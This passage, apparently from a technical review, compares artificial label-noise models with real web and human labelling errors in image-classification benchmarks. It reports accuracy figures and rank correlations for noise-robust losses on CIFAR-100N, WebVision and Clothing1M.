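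Image-dependent flips tend to reduce accuracy at lower noise rates than class-dependent flips do, but more gradually. With s = 2, accuracy at 40% noise was almost five points lower under image-dependent flips than under class-dependent flips, but at 80% noise it was ten points higher. With s = 1, average accuracy at 40% noise was higher under image-dependent flips only because of SCE, which scored 74.7% with them and 57.4% with class-dependent flips. The other three methods scored between one and four points lower under image-dependent flips. On CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, accuracy averaged over all methods and spreads was 40.6% with image-dependent flips and 45.1% with class-dependent flips. Oyen and colleagues give no standard deviations for these image experiments, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

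A separate experiment used artificial points instead of pictures and varied which examples got wrong labels. Flipping the labels of the points farthest from the class boundaries did the most harm, even at 10% or 20% noise. But when every point was equally likely to be mislabelled and only the choice of wrong label depended on the point, accuracy was indistinguishable from accuracy under class-dependent noise. Accuracy may therefore depend more on which pictures are mislabelled than on which wrong labels they get. A generator that sets each picture's error rate at random doesn't capture this effect, because its errors aren't concentrated on any particular kind of picture.

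### Errors from the web

WebVision and Clothing1M contain labelling errors that nobody added on purpose, but their exact noise rates are unknown because not all of their training images have verified labels. Based on a checked subset, about 38% of Clothing1M's labels are wrong, but there is no such estimate for WebVision.

The WebVision results are inconsistent, even though both 2026 papers used 50 of its classes and a 50-layer network. GCE beat CE by 69.9% to 65.5% in Hu and Ma's experiments but lost by 59.4% to 61.2% in those of Lemire Paquin and colleagues. JAL-CE trailed GCE by two points on WebVision, after beating it easily in both artificial tests at 40% noise. On Clothing1M, Hu and Ma's losses all scored between 68.0% and 70.0%, too close to rank them clearly.

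Among the nine losses with scores on every test, the rank correlation with WebVision results is 0.58 for 40% uniform noise and 0.72 for 40% class-dependent noise. With Clothing1M, the correlations are 0.67 and 0.80. Class-dependent noise correlates slightly better with both datasets, the reverse of CIFAR-100N, but with only nine losses and such small differences, these results don't show which type of noise is the better predictor.

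In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) controlled the rate of real web labelling errors in a training set. They collected pictures from image searches, had three to five people check each label, and replaced a chosen share of the correctly labelled training images with wrongly labelled ones from the web. Many of these wrongly labelled images belong to none of the dataset's classes, and no transition matrix can describe that kind of error.

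Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with uniform noise at ten noise levels from 0% to 80%. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, networks trained from scratch in the ordinary way had an average best-epoch accuracy of 64.9% with web errors and 58.3% with uniform noise. Their method, MentorMix, raised the average by 2.1 points with web errors and 12.6 points with uniform noise. The web errors were less harmful than uniform noise but much harder to overcome, similar to the human errors in CIFAR-100N.

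### A diagnosis or a prediction?

Jiang and colleagues warn that methods that perform well on artificial noise may not work as well on real errors from the web. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) reports that many text classification methods helped with artificial noise but not with real mistakes. Both comparisons used uniform noise, so they don't show that class-dependent noise would predict performance on real errors any better. They are strong evidence that uniform noise exaggerates how much a method helps, but the evidence that it leads to choosing the wrong method is more mixed. In Hu and Ma's experiments, the ranking of losses under uniform noise matched their ranking on CIFAR-100N almost perfectly.

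Artificial noise is useful because it can show why a method fails. CIFAR-100N has one noise rate and one set of labels, so if a loss does badly on it, the cause could be the number of errors, their concentration on a few wrong labels or which images are mislabelled. Comparing uniform noise with pair-flip noise at the same rate isolates the effect of concentration. The finding that the images matter on CIFAR-10 also required artificial noise, because it came from comparing human labels with labels drawn from the human transition matrix.

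Human labels aren't a universal standard either. CIFAR-100N records the mistakes of online workers who had a few minutes to label five small, blurry pictures. Radiologists or a web crawler would produce a different matrix of errors. Someone choosing a loss for a dataset could check a random sample of its labels by hand, see whether the mislabelled images in each class are mostly labelled as one similar class or as many different ones, and give more weight to the artificial test that better matches those errors. The choice should still rest on accuracy on correctly labelled images from that dataset, because matching the matrix wasn't enough on CIFAR-10.
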